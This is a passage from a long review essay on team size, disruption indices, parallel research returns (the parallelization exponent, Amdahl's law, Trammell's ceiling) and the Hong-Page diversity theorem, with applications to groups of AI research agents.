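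Deleting references may overcorrect, however. If a paper by ten people has 40 references and loses 25 of them at random, the paper it mainly builds on will often be among those deleted. Later papers that cite both will then be treated as if they had not cited the older one. A single-author paper with 15 references keeps them all, including the most important. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain, and they present the exercise as a diagnosis of the index rather than a measurement of the effect of team size.

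They also propose a new measure, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. This measure rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. When a Nobel Prize paper and an ordinary paper are drawn at random, the new measure ranks the prize paper higher 98 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the old index.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They returned to the sodium paper, which extended another group's work on a condensate of rubidium atoms from earlier that year. The sodium paper scores −0.55 on the original index in their data. It scores +0.61 on the new measure, because that measure gives the rubidium paper no more weight than minor references on magnetic and optical traps. The new measure classes 106 of 107 Nobel Prize papers as disruptive, all of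 which the original index classes as developing.

The algebra explains why. Let N be the number of later papers that cite the paper in question, a the number of those that also cite a given reference, and b the number that cite only the reference. The score for that reference is then

d = (N − 2a) / (N + b)

The score against a reference can be negative only if more than half of the N papers also cite that reference, which is impossible if the reference has fewer than N/2 citations in total. A paper with 1,000 citations scores at least 0.8 against any reference with 100. Lin, Yang and Wu conclude that long reference lists, which contain many obscure papers, raise the new measure. The formula also suggests a simpler problem, because a paper scores higher the more citations it has compared with its references, and larger teams get more citations. The new measure may therefore largely reflect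 popularity, which would also explain its success with prize-winning papers.

Lin, Yang and Wu also compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. At each length, multi-author papers were more likely than single-author papers to be in the bottom 5 percent of D, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more. This is the best current evidence that large teams do more work that strongly develops existing ideas, because differences in the number of references can't explain it. But the result covers only the developing end of the scale. Large teams might also be overrepresented at the disruptive end once reference lists are equally long, because papers with many citations tend to have scores further from zero in both directions.

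The 2019 study's claim about large teams has therefore held up better than its claim about small ones. Large teams probably do develop existing ideas more often. Whether small teams produce more of the breakthroughs depends on the measure used, and all the measures have known faults.

The evidence from prizes is also mixed. Wu, Wang and Evans found that small disruptive teams were overrepresented among Nobel Prize papers. Huang and Xie found that prize-winning papers averaged 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades. Averages are a poor guide here, because one paper with 1,000 authors would raise the average of 500 papers by about two.

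### Missing references

A paper with no references in the database gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because n_j and n_k are then both zero. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) checked a random sample of 100 such papers and found that 93 did have references, which the database had failed to record. They were challenging a 2023 study that reported a steep decline in disruption since 1945. When they removed the papers with a score of 1, the decline in disruption among papers almost disappeared.

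In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) defended the finding of a decline. They found that about 20 percent of the critics' sample wasn't research but items such as editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Curious George books, few of which could be expected to cite anything. When they reran the analysis on the critics' preferred data, excluding papers without references, average disruption still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. *Nature* published the criticism and a reply in August 2026, and The Economist judged that it was still unclear whether science is slowing down.

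These errors could also affect comparisons of team size, because older papers have fewer authors and are more likely to have gaps in their records. A database that is missing the references of many papers from the 1950s will make small teams look disruptive. But this can't be the main explanation, because Huang and Xie left out every paper with fewer than five recorded references, and the original index still fell as teams grew.

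### Which projects attract large teams

Even a perfect index wouldn't separate the effect of team size from the effect of the project, because scientists choose a team to suit the project. A physicist may write up an odd idea alone but join 40 colleagues to test a well-known prediction with an expensive instrument. Comparing papers by the same author doesn't solve this problem, because the projects still differ.

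Wu, Wang and Evans control for topic, which rules out the crudest version of the objection, that large teams work in less disruptive fields. But two papers on the same topic can be at different stages. One may pose a problem and the other may solve it ten years later, even though their titles and abstracts use similar words. Huang and Xie also concede that their opposite result could reflect resources, choice of topic or who gets to join a collaboration.

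In the 2019 study, among papers that acknowledged money from large government funders, small teams developed existing work as much as large teams did. The possible reasons the study gives include cautious reviewers, applicants who anticipate that caution, and teams that stick to the plan they promised. If any of these is right, small teams lose their tendency to disrupt when they have to get a project approved in advance.

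### Flat teams and remote teams

Team size may also matter because large teams tend to have a hierarchy. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) used 89,575 statements in which authors reported who had done what for a paper. It classed activities such as conceiving, designing and writing as leadership, and activities such as collecting data as support. A team's lead ratio is the share of its members who led, so a team of eight with two leaders has a ratio of 0.25.

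Teams with a higher ratio produced more novel combinations of topics and were less likely to develop existing ideas. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. The pattern held when Xu and colleagues compared the same person in teams of the same size but different ratios. Most of this evidence rests on estimates. Only a small fraction of papers carry contribution statements, so the researchers used a machine learning model to predict the ratio for 16.4 million others. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported values. The researchers say the causes remain unclear. A leader may need many assistants because the project is routine.

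*Do more heads imply better performance* (2026) compares teams matched on size, field, year and other features. Teams in which more than 80 percent of members were thought leaders produced papers with more impact than teams in which at most 20 percent were, but the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. *Not Just Large* (2026), based on 150,817 papers with contribution statements, reports that teams are becoming flatter in every country it covers. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that the share of hierarchical teams rose from 50 percent in 1950 to 70 percent in 2015. The periods and definitions differ, but the conflict is a reason not to rely too heavily on either measure.

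Distance also changes who does the thinking. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compares teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. The share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from 28 percent for teams in one place to 22 percent for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometers apart. Controlling for field, period, team size and individual authors shrank the gap to 20.4 against 19.5 percent, so most of the raw difference came from who works remotely and on what.

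The change in roles was larger. When the same scientists moved from a local team to a remote one, the probability that they helped conceive the research fell from 63 to 51 percent, while their part in performing experiments hardly changed. Lin, Frey and Wu suggest that early ideas are hard to put into words and easier to work out in person, whereas a finished plan is easy to communicate remotely.

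Better tools may have removed this handicap. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, studied more than ten million teams from 1961 to 2020 and found that, since 2010, remote teams had become more likely than local ones to make breakthroughs. The University of Oxford's *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely* credits tools such as Zoom, Google Drive and Slack. But papers from the 2010s had only had a few years to gather citations when the study was done, and the dispute over team size shows that such a short period can change a result.

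### Who is on the team

A team can also be large without containing many different points of view. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation*, tried to measure this using 260 million papers. They grouped each team's members by who had written papers together before, then divided the number of separate groups by the number of members. Six authors who form two groups of three, with no earlier papers between the groups, score 2/6.

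Teams that connected more clusters were more disruptive on average, and the advantage was greater in large teams. In the fitted model, larger teams still had lower disruption scores unless their structural diversity was about 1.8 standard deviations above average. The effect is very small for any single paper, and all the variables in the model, including structural diversity and team size, together explain only 1.4 percent of the variation in disruption. Structural diversity is also an indirect measure of cognitive diversity, because people who have never met may have read the same books and old collaborators may disagree.

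Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, studied 6.6 million medical papers. Among teams of more than six, those with both men and women had a 10.2 percent chance of writing a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, compared with 8.9 percent for teams of one gender. The mixed teams were also more likely to cite unusual combinations of journals, a common measure of novelty.

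Mixed teams also had more varied expertise and wider networks, which seem to explain part of this association. When Yang and colleagues held these constant, the association became weaker but didn't vanish. They don't claim that gender balance causes better papers. Good departments may both attract more women and do better research for other reasons. The result still somewhat supports the idea that varied knowledge helps.

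### Which causes could apply to AI agents

Caution about risk is the proposed cause that depends most on human careers. Wu, Wang and Evans argue that large teams need a steady stream of funding and success, so a failure does them more harm. An agent has no salary or reputation to lose, and a developer can tell it to spend a week on an idea that will probably fail, though someone still has to pay for that week. The results for funded teams suggest that teams can become cautious simply because their projects need approval in advance. A developer who approves only runs with predictable results could make a group of agents cautious in the same way.

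The need for consensus doesn't depend on careers. The 2019 study cites earlier experiments in which people in larger groups produced fewer ideas and tended to neutralize each other's views. Agents that have to agree on one plan could easily lose dissenting views too, as most groups did in Anthropic's test of pooling information. But a developer, unlike a university department, can run the agents separately and look at all their plans before any discussion.

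Groups of agents are often hierarchical. One lead agent with sixty subagents has a lead ratio, as Xu and colleagues define it, of less than 0.02, which would be extreme for a human team. Hierarchy may do less harm among copies, because a subagent with the same weights as its leader would often have had the same ideas, whereas a professor who ignores a student's ideas loses something that only the student knew. The harm is greater when subagents find something in their own work that contradicts the plan and have no way to change the plan.

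Copies of one model probably rely on the same recent literature even more than human scientists do, but for a different reason. Among human scientists, this reliance grows with team size. A single copy already has whatever preference for popular ideas its training produced, and every other copy shares it, so neither adding agents nor splitting them into small teams will correct it. A developer could start each agent with a different set of old or neglected papers, which is much easier than persuading a hundred scientists to read them.

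## Diminishing returns to parallel research

Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress only if they all find different things and never wait for each other. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas to test, and every researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others picked. A hundred researchers will test about 63 different ideas and 200 will test about 87, so doubling the group increases the number of ideas tested by only 37 percent, because much of the newcomers' work repeats somebody else's. Copies of one model will overlap even more if they prefer the same ideas, as the agents of Wen and colleagues did when nobody assigned them research directions.

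Waiting also limits the gains from adding researchers. While a laboratory trains a large model to test a new method, a thousand extra researchers could start other projects, but they couldn't finish this one any sooner.

### The parallelization exponent

Growth economists usually summarize the losses from parallel research in one number, the parallelization exponent λ. They assume that N researchers working at once make progress in proportion to N to the power λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The assumption goes back to a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Economists call the effect "stepping on toes" because researchers duplicate each other's work.

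| λ | Effect of doubling the researchers | 1,000 researchers compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times as fast | 16 times as fast |
| 0.55 | 1.5 times as fast | 45 times as fast |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times as fast | 178 times as fast |
| 1 | 2 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |

The exponent is one part of a larger equation, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses in a form equivalent to this:

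growth rate of technology = δ N^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The stepping-on-toes effect applies to people who work at the same time, whereas ideas getting harder to find would slow down even a researcher who worked alone for a century.

Tadepalli also points out a weakness of the standard version, which counts researchers in units of productivity and adds them up. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, a thousand copies of a model that can't do a certain research task may be no more useful for that task than one copy, whatever the value of λ.

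### Where the estimates come from

From historical growth data, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, not λ itself. For technology (A) to grow at a constant rate, N^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, where N is the number of researchers. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives this result in more general terms.

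An influential 2020 study of US productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put this ratio at about 0.32. That figure fits λ = 1 and β = 3.1, where researchers never duplicate each other's work but ideas get harder to find very quickly, just as well as it fits λ = 0.4 and β = 1.25. Both cases produce the same history as long as growth is steady, but if the number of researchers rose 1,000-fold overnight, progress would become 1,000 times as fast in the first case and 16 times as fast in the second. Bloom and colleagues assumed λ = 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring the returns to research, finds no support for that assumption in their paper or data, and concludes that anyone who accepts it needs independent reasons.

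Forecasters have therefore mostly chosen values of λ that seem reasonable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, so that a hundredfold increase in research effort makes progress about 30 times as fast, but acknowledges that λ is hard to separate from β. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has given 0.55 as his median. He has also used 0.4, which was about the harshest penalty he had heard of and which he believes comes from studies of software engineering. The GitHub data discussed earlier imply 0.5 to 0.6, but they measure how much code teams produce, not how much they discover.

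Greenblatt's reasoning suggests that one value of λ may not fit every group size. With λ = 0.4, 1,000 average researchers at OpenAI would equal one average researcher working at 16 times normal speed, which he finds hard to believe. The same exponent implies that they would equal 100 researchers working at 2.5 times normal speed, which he finds reasonable. So λ could be fairly high when a group grows from one to 100 and lower when it grows from 100 to 1,000. People also define λ differently. Some include the limited supply of computing power for experiments, while others count only the losses from dividing up the thinking, so two forecasters may disagree about the number because they are using different definitions.

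### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a different formula for a related problem. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from running a fixed job on N processors when a fraction p of the work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 5 percent of the work is sequential, 20 processors finish the job about 10 times as fast as one, and 100 processors finish it about 17 times as fast. Adding more processors can never make it more than 20 times as fast. These figures come from the formula in the discussion of Brooks's law, without the communication overhead.

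Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies of the same model. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, assigned in advance to minimize coordination, and the researchers varied how many depended on others. When 18 subtasks were independent, teams worked 2.19 times as fast as a single agent on average, significantly below the law's upper limit. When 16 depended on each other, adding agents gave almost no speedup. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short of the limit on the easily divided tasks, so most of the shortfall came from the other two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

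Amdahl's law and the parallelization exponent predict very different speedups for large groups. With an exponent of λ = 0.4, a million researchers would make progress 251 times as fast as one, and adding more would increase the speed without limit. Under Amdahl's law, if 5 percent of the work is sequential, a million researchers would be less than 20 times as fast as one. But Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job. A laboratory with a million researchers would also start more projects, so total research output could keep growing even if no project finished sooner.

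### Trammell's ceiling

In a July 2026 article, Trammell accepts that returns to extra researchers have diminished in the past, but objects to assuming that they always diminish at the same rate. He gives the counterexample of a robot factory. If doubling the number of researchers always sped up progress by the same proportion, enough engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes.

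He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology". He uses that term for the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. At any given time, this technology limits how many researchers can do useful work. Better technology would let more of them contribute later, but developing it is also research and takes time.

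Adding agents to a project does little good if they can't keep track of its state or the hardware can't support them. In September 2026, Anthropic published a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a computer can check every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces were ready to work on. When Anthropic later tried to run larger teams on one shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine and using a shared database made a team of 1,000 possible.

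Trammell distinguishes three cases for a world in which AI does all research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the ceiling never matters, and the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly than the supply grows but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later than those models predict. If it improves only fast enough to keep growth exponential, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. We can't tell from history which case applies, because the supply of researchers has seldom grown fast enough to hit the ceiling.

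Trammell argues that there are too many possible experiments to get around the ceiling by running them all at once. In Trammell's example, a model with 10 trillion parameters of one bit each has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all.

Copies of one model have the correlated biases that Trammell illustrated with Einstein and Bohr, so a group of copies runs out of different plans sooner than a group of equally able people, which lowers the ceiling. But copies are also easier to coordinate, so he thinks replacing human researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal in one jump, even before AI teams become as diverse as he expects. He still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion, and presents the ceiling as a reason to doubt forecasts of its timing.

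It is hard to deny that a ceiling exists at any given moment, but Trammell doesn't estimate where it lies. The ceiling also need not be sharp. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which credits Trammell with the idea, suggests that a growing population of AI researchers would take the most easily divided tasks first. Each additional researcher would then add less, and λ would fall gradually as the group grew.

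### The case for large gains

The best-known case that automated researchers would speed up AI progress enormously is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer with enough hardware to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies. Forethought expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

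The size of the group matters less to this argument than the feedback between software efficiency and the number of researchers. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and each doubling of software efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes two papers. If the second takes six papers and the third 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second takes three papers and the third 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up.

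This example assumes that two researchers write twice as many papers as one. With λ = 0.55, they write only about 1.5 times as many, and the doublings in the explosive case take 2, 2.05 and 2.1 months. The stepping-on-toes effect is therefore enough to make progress slow down gradually instead of accelerating.

Forethought's conclusion could still be right, because its case rests on historical data as well as the example. Forethought asks how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if the answer is above one. The estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. These estimates measure effort by the number of human researchers, so they already include duplication among them. A low λ alone doesn't undermine the estimates, but they become unreliable if λ falls as the group grows far beyond its historical size,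 or if copies duplicate each other's work more than people do.

Forethought is also more cautious about the initial speedup than one might expect from the number of copies it projects. It guesses that software efficiency, which had been doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two. Progress would be three to six times as fast, with perhaps hundreds or thousands of times as much research labor. Even if labor increased only a hundredfold, this speedup would imply an exponent below 0.4.

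Newer models differ on how likely the feedback is to sustain itself. Tadepalli separates how many research tasks AI can do from how much it gets done per unit of computing power, and finds that an explosion needs rapid improvement in both. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add that a growing economy can pay for more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

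### Researchers who don't stack

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled researchers would not finish the job in close to a quarter of the time. In his experience, anyone with enough vision to lead alignment research starts a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. Assistants and collaborators might make such a person twice as fast.

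Soares illustrates this with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years, so adding more leaders saves no time. If the approaches take different amounts of time, more leaders do help, because one of them may have picked a faster approach. If each approach takes between 10 and 50 years, with every duration equally likely, one leader needs 30 years on average. The fastest of four needs 18 years on average, and adding another 35 leaders only reduces that to 11.

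Soares's evidence is mainly his own experience, including failed attempts to get several leading researchers to work in one direction, and he acknowledges that others might succeed. His explanation is that human researchers can apparently make progress only by following an intuition that few others share. Copies of one model could probably combine their efforts more effectively, because they have similar intuitions and a developer can tell all of them to pursue the same approach. But the group would then explore fewer approaches, and in Soares's model the main benefit of a larger group is that somebody may be on a shorter path.

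### Faster thinking and more copies

A developer with a fixed amount of hardware can often choose between running more copies of a model and running fewer copies faster. Higher speed shortens all of the work, including the sequential steps that extra copies can't shorten. The earlier project has 50 hours of sequential work and 1,000 hours that a group can divide. Ignoring communication, ten copies would finish it in 150 hours, while one copy working ten times as fast would finish in 105. A thousand copies would still need 51 hours, compared with about one hour for a single copy working a thousand times as fast.

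Greenblatt compared the effects of adding workers and speeding them up, using an imaginary AI company whose automated workers are 50 times as numerous as a normal company's staff and 50 times as fast. With λ = 0.4, the extra workers add only as much as making the original ones five times as fast, so most of the company's advantage would come from speed.

Faster thinking does not shorten an experiment that is already running. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system of agents that spent 104 hours on research into post-training, the later stages of training a language model. The agents spent 87 percent of their session time waiting for experiments and 3.6 percent reasoning. If their reasoning had taken no time, the work would have gone about 4 percent faster. More copies could have run more experiments at once, but only with more hardware. The agents' own computing made up 9 percent of the total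 cost of about $11,800, and almost all the rest went on the chips that ran the experiments.

The need to run experiments also limits parallel research outside software. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controlled its own robot and tested a different way of training it. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a training method that worked, but extra agents without robots would have had nothing to test on. Forethought expects algorithmic progress to make experiments cheaper and faster, which would ease this limit over time.

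Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) compared the two inputs more directly in *Avalon-M1*. They trained one model to act as both a chief executive and up to eight specialists. They then let a single agent think until it had used as many tokens as the whole group. The single agent recovered about four fifths of the group's gain, so most of the gain came from more thinking rather than from having several agents. However, the researchers estimated that the group reached similar scores in about a third of the time. If all nine agents were working, this threefold speedup corresponds to λ = 0.5, since 9 to the power 0.5 is 3.

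### Measurements with AI agents

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for the same length of time. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Fixing the time separates the effect of crowding from the slowdown that every project eventually faces as the easy improvements run out. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far they raise the ceiling. He has also suggested studying past improvements to NanoGPT to see which depended on earlier ones and which could have been found simultaneously.

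Two experiments from 2026 used a very similar problem with few agents. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did no better than one at improving the training of nanochat, another small language model. They did help on the three other tasks, raising the best score on one by 21 percent. Progress also flattened as sessions grew longer, even when agents could communicate. Making agents drop their old sessions and start again helped. Part of the apparent limit on the number of agents may therefore come from agents getting stuck in their earlier thinking.

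*AutoScientists* (2026) compared groups of two, four and nine agents on nanochat. Their final results differed by less than half a percent. The groups needed roughly 26, 10 and 8 rounds respectively, with every agent acting once per round. Going from four agents to nine saved only about two rounds, while the total number of agent turns rose from about 40 to 72. These are projections that assume perfectly parallel work, and they come from a single problem, but they suggest that extra agents can help a group reach its plateau sooner without improving the final result.

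Experiments with many more agents have mostly used tasks that were already solved. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to recreate pandoc, an existing document converter. One agent's version passed 34 percent of the tests, 128 agents reached 51 percent, and 1,024 agents reached 55 percent. Speed is better than final scores for comparison with λ, because scores must flatten as they approach 100 percent. The group of 128 had passed 30 percent of the tests by the half-hour check, and a group of eight had done so only by the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which gives λ = 0.4. This estimate is very rough because the researchers checked progress only at intervals, and it comes from recreating a program rather than from research.

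A group of 1,000 agents also reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the dozens of agents that wrote the original. Martin calls the result a toy experiment. It can't be used to estimate λ because the larger group ran a different model, started with 47 results that the earlier agents had already proved, and received a list of 60 statements that divided up the work.

How a group works together seems to affect its returns as much as its size does. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that 20 agents working independently achieve 60 to 94 percent of the gain that about 100 achieve. When agents worked in teams, each agent added between the tenth and the twentieth was worth about twice as much as an extra independent one. With 100 agents, several medium-sized teams did better than one big team or 100 independent agents. In Park, Kontonis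 and colleagues' *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), a team that shared its findings solved as many unfamiliar puzzles as an independent group four times its size. Independent agents could still do better when the computing budget was small or when they had no clear measure of progress, which is common in research.

The largest effect of organization comes from *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 hard mathematical problems. Independent agents solved 8 of them and a team of four solved 13. A system designed to explore alternative lines of reasoning and have a team check each promising answer solved 18. All three setups used the same model, so the difference came from how the agents worked and how much computing they used. The sample is small, but the result supports Trammell's view that the ceiling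 depends on methods that developers can improve.

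## How differences between people help a group solve problems

In most of the experiments described so far, all the agents in a group ran the same model, so larger groups had more workers but not more kinds of worker. A person who joins a human team, however, usually thinks a little differently from the others. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) asked whether such differences can help a group more than ability does. They imagined an organization that tests 1,000 applicants for a difficult job and finds them all fairly capable. It could hire the 20 highest scorers or 20 applicants at random. They concluded that, under certain conditions, the random 20 will do better.

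By diversity they meant cognitive diversity, and they warned that demographically diverse groups often have more conflict and less trust.

### A search around a ring

Hong and Page modeled problem solving as a search for a high value on a ring of 2,000 points. Each point is a possible solution, and its value, a random number between 0 and 100, is the quality of that solution. A solver consists of three different step sizes between 1 and 12, in a fixed order, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers.

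Suppose the solver (1, 4, 11) starts at point 50. It first checks the point one ahead, 51, and moves there if the value is higher. It does the same with the point 4 ahead of its current position, then 11 ahead, then 1 again. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. A solver's ability is the average value it ends on, over all 2,000 starting points.

The first member of the team searches for a better solution until it gets stuck, and the second continues from there. They keep taking turns until they reach a solution that no member can improve.

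This is why a team of identical solvers does no better than one. If the solver (1, 4, 11) stops at point 300, it does so because points 301, 304 and 311 all have lower values. Any copy of it would check the same three points and stop there too. The solver (2, 7, 9) would check points 302, 307 and 309 instead. If one of those has a higher value than point 300, the team moves there, and the first solver may then be able to make progress again.

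In one typical run, individual solvers scored between 84.3 and 87.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 on their own and scored 93.2 as a team, while ten solvers picked at random averaged 85.6 on their own and scored 94.7 as a team. Over 50 runs, the random teams averaged 94.53 and the teams of the best solvers averaged 92.56. The gap grew when solvers could use steps of up to 20. It shrank when teams had 20 members instead of ten, because the 20 best solvers were more varied than the ten best.

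The best solvers resemble each other because the same few step sizes work well on a particular ring. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation on 1,000 rings, and the random team beat the team of best solvers on 97.6 percent of them. On one ring, the nine best solvers had only five step sizes between them, and all nine used both 4 and 12. Random teams have far more step sizes. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that nearly half of random teams of ten had all twelve.

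At a point with a value of 90, each step size has a 10 percent chance of leading to a higher value. A solver with three step sizes therefore has an estimated 73 percent chance (0.9³) of getting stuck there. The chance falls to 59 percent for a team with five different step sizes and 28 percent for a team with all twelve.

### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem about solvers in general. They assume that a solver never ends on a worse solution than it started with, and that running the same solver again from where it stopped changes nothing. They also assume that the problem is too hard for any solver to find the best solution from every starting point, but that for every other solution, the population contains at least one kind of solver that can improve on it. Their last assumption is that one kind of solver is better on average than all the others.

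Solvers are drawn at random from this population, and each kind can be drawn any number of times. According to the theorem, with probability 1 there are numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ < N, such that a random team of N₁ solvers beats a team of the N₁ best solvers from a pool of N.

In the first step of the proof, the random team grows. If the rarest kind of solver makes up a share m of the population, the chance that a team of n solvers can't improve on a particular inferior solution is at most (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance approaches zero as n grows, so a large enough random team almost always finds the best solution. In the second step, the pool of solvers grows until it contains so many copies of the single best kind that the N₁ best solvers are all of that kind. A team of these identical solvers gets stuck wherever one of them would alone, which sometimes happens, so it does worse than the random team.

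### Thompson's objection

The result became popular far beyond economics. People cited it in arguments for democracy over rule by experts, and in a brief to the US Supreme Court on diversity in the armed forces. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that it supports no such conclusions. She first pointed out an error in the theorem, which can fail when two solutions have the same value because a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything. Page had already fixed this in a 2007 book by adding an assumption that rules out ties.

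Thompson's larger complaint was that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its assumptions already guarantee that all kinds of solver together find the best solution and that the best kind alone sometimes doesn't, so the theorem adds little to them. She illustrated this with a die on which each face stands for one kind of solver. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six faces. Ten thousand throws will include the best face far more than 50 times, so the best 50 of the 10,000 will all be the same. The random 50 therefore do better than the best 50, but the example relies on choosing 50 solvers from only six kinds, which is unlike real hiring.

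But an AI developer can do something like this, so the objection is weaker for copies of a model than for job applicants. Thompson herself noted that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten people probably wouldn't. Copies of a language model fall somewhere in between, because their attempts vary and a developer can assign each a different wall.

Thompson also argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. She assembled teams with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the median random team. But that measure compares solvers position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they use the same three step sizes. A team can therefore get the maximum score with only a few step sizes.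 Grim and colleagues instead chose teams that covered as many step sizes as possible, and these clearly beat random teams. Daniel Singer, one of those colleagues, made the case against Thompson at greater length in a 2019 article. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), rejected her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but thought her discussion of randomness was valuable.

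Variety therefore explains the simulation's result, as long as it means a larger stock of useful moves. Thompson was right that the theorem is of little use to an employer. It shows that a random team wins for some team size and some pool size, but both might be enormous, so it gives no reason to expect ten particular people to win. Political philosophers still disagree about the theorem's relevance to democracy, and Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have dismissed it too quickly.

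### When the best solvers win

A random ring offers nothing to be expert at, because the value of one point gives no clue about the value of the next. Grim and colleagues found that a solver's score on one ring did not predict its score on another, and they suggested that the "best" solvers would be better described as the luckiest. By contrast, a real expert on fuel efficiency should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's.

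To make expertise possible, they assigned random values to only some of the points and connected these with straight lines, which gave the ring slopes and valleys. Some step sizes then became useful on almost every ring. A step of 1 climbs any slope, and a step of 12 has the best chance of jumping across a valley. Once the random points were more than about four places apart on average, teams of the best solvers slightly outscored random teams. With an average distance of six, teams of the best solvers scored 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.756 for random teams.

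Random teams again did better than teams of the best solvers when solvers could choose from a wider range of steps, roughly when the longest step was at least three times the average distance between the random points. They also did better when the relay became a tournament, in which all members search from the same point and the team moves to the best point anyone has found. Small teams benefited more from having the best solvers, while large teams benefited more from variety. In many respects, teams that mixed the best solvers with random ones did better than teams made up of only one kind.

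Reijula and Kuorikoski added to the ring a staircase of rising values that can be climbed only with certain combinations of step sizes. Teams of the best solvers won when the team was small and the staircase required few different steps, while random teams had a slight advantage when the team was large and the staircase required many. Reijula and Kuorikoski found no systematic difference between the two kinds of team in a model from an earlier Hong and Page paper, where each solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions. They think diversity probably helps groups solve problems, but that these models can't show when it outweighs ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) revises the assumptions and derives a theorem in which ability beats diversity.

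Page argues in *Making the Difference* that diverse tools can be worth more together than separately, because one person's improvement may give another person something new to work with. A new member could then contribute more than the previous one did. This sometimes happened in Reijula and Kuorikoski's simulations, where a third solver added more than the second in 23 percent of cases and an eighth added more than the seventh in 12 percent. On average, though, each additional solver contributed less than the one before.

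### Spreading researchers over rival approaches

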